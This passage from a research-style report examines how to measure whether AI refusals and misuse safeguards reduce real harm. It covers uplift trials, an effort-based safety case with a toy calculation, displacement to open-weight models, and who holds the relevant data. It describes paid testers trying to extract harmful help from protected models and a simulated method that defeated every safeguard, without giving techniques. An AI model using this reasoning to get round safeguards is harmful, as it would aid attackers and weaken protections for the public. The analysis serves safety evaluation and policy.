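Hong and colleagues compared a group with unrestricted AI to a group without AI. A trial about refusals could add two more groups, one using the best closed model with its safeguards on and the other using the best open-weight model. Comparing the open-weight group with the unrestricted one would show how much a person loses by switching to an open-weight model after being refused.

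The groups would have to be much bigger than the groups of 76 or 77 people in that study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial needs about 430 people in each group. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured how far each person got instead of counting only complete successes.

These trials can't estimate how many people would attempt an attack, or how many would give up after a refusal, because the volunteers aren't planning one. The results also go out of date when a better open-weight model appears.

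### Safety cases based on effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its central measurement is how much the safeguards slow down someone seeking harmful help.

Experts write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need. Skilled testers, paid according to their success, then try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long they take. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add.

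Suppose someone with an unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting the same answers from the protected model takes an extra *E*(*r*) days. If *f*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days with the unprotected model and *g*(*t*) is the chance with the protected one, then:

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *f*(*r*/*Q*)

The safeguards make it take longer to get a given set of answers, but they don't change what someone can achieve with those answers. If 20 requests normally take 10 days and the safeguards add another 10, someone has the same chance of success after 20 days as they would have had after 10 without the safeguards.

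Suppose 100 people a year each spend 20 days on an attempt, with these invented chances of success:

- With the unprotected model, 10% succeed, or 10 people.
- With the protected model, they get only 10 days' worth of help, and 5% succeed, or 5 people.
- Without this model, 3% succeed, or 3 people.

The unprotected model adds 7 successes and the protected one adds 2, so the safeguards remove 71% of the uplift. The full calculation also allows for people giving up after different lengths of time, and multiplies the number of successes by the expected damage from each. (The published formula for risk without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

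The answer depends heavily on the third figure, the baseline chance of success, because of displacement: people refused by one model can switch to another. If an open-weight model already gave people a 5% chance of success, the protected model would add nothing and the unprotected one would add only 5 successes. The experts who estimate the baseline therefore have to include other AI models and update their estimate when better ones appear.

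Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They assume that a fixed number of people make an attempt each year and that the AI affects their success only by saving time. The model therefore leaves out anyone a refusal scares off, which makes safeguards look less effective than they are. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, not well-funded groups. It also suits attacks that take weeks of work better than harms that need only a few answers.

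The estimate has to change as people find new weaknesses, so the developer would keep testing after release and fix serious problems within a month. In one simulation, a method that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the model's help. Those three months depend on the simulation's assumptions, and a faster attack would leave less time for a fix.

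Researchers could first check the method on a common harm. They could estimate how much effort it takes to get fake reviews from a protected model, predict the fall in fake reviews, and compare the prediction with the result of the regional trial. A wrong prediction would be a good reason to distrust the method for catastrophes, but a correct one would support it only modestly, because people who write fake reviews probably give up more easily than people planning an attack.

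### Who holds the data

| Data | Who holds them | Use in a study |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filter scores, bans and later requests | AI companies | How many people ask again or stop |
| Dates and places of each policy change | AI companies | Which users to compare |
| Use of several models by the same person | Panel companies and services such as OpenRouter | How many people switch |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Sites that host the files | Rough signs of switching, but not what people do with the models |
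| Reports of fraud, abuse and attacks | Police, banks, platforms and helplines | Whether total harm falls |

No single organisation has all the data such a study would need, and the hardest part is connecting a refusal at one company with what the same person does elsewhere. OpenRouter could in principle see when a customer resends a refused request to a different model, if it kept the right records. Those records would cover only people who use both models through OpenRouter.

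People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and legal problems, so there are good reasons not to let researchers link these records freely. Each company could instead replace names and email addresses with matching codes, and an independent body could publish only totals. Hua similarly released data with codes in place of GitHub usernames. But small totals can still identify someone, and people who use false names or stolen accounts would be hard to match.

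Keeping records for longer also has drawbacks. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with them. Thirty days is too short for a study that follows people for several months. A company could delete the conversations on time and keep only a coded record of the type of request, whether the model refused, and whether the person asked again.

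Incident-reporting laws could supply a fuller count of serious cases than the examples companies choose to publish, but they wouldn't count attacks that refusals prevented. To help show whether refusals reduce misuse, the laws would also have to require companies to report regularly how many distinct accounts a model refused in each category, what share asked again, and when each safeguard changed in each country. Police could help by recording which AI tools a suspect tried, including any that refused.

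Outside assessors could check the parts that companies can't publish. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June change. Such tests measure how well a model resists misuse, but not what people do after a refusal. To study that, assessors would need access to account records, ideally at several companies at once, and the freedom to publish results that a company doesn't like.
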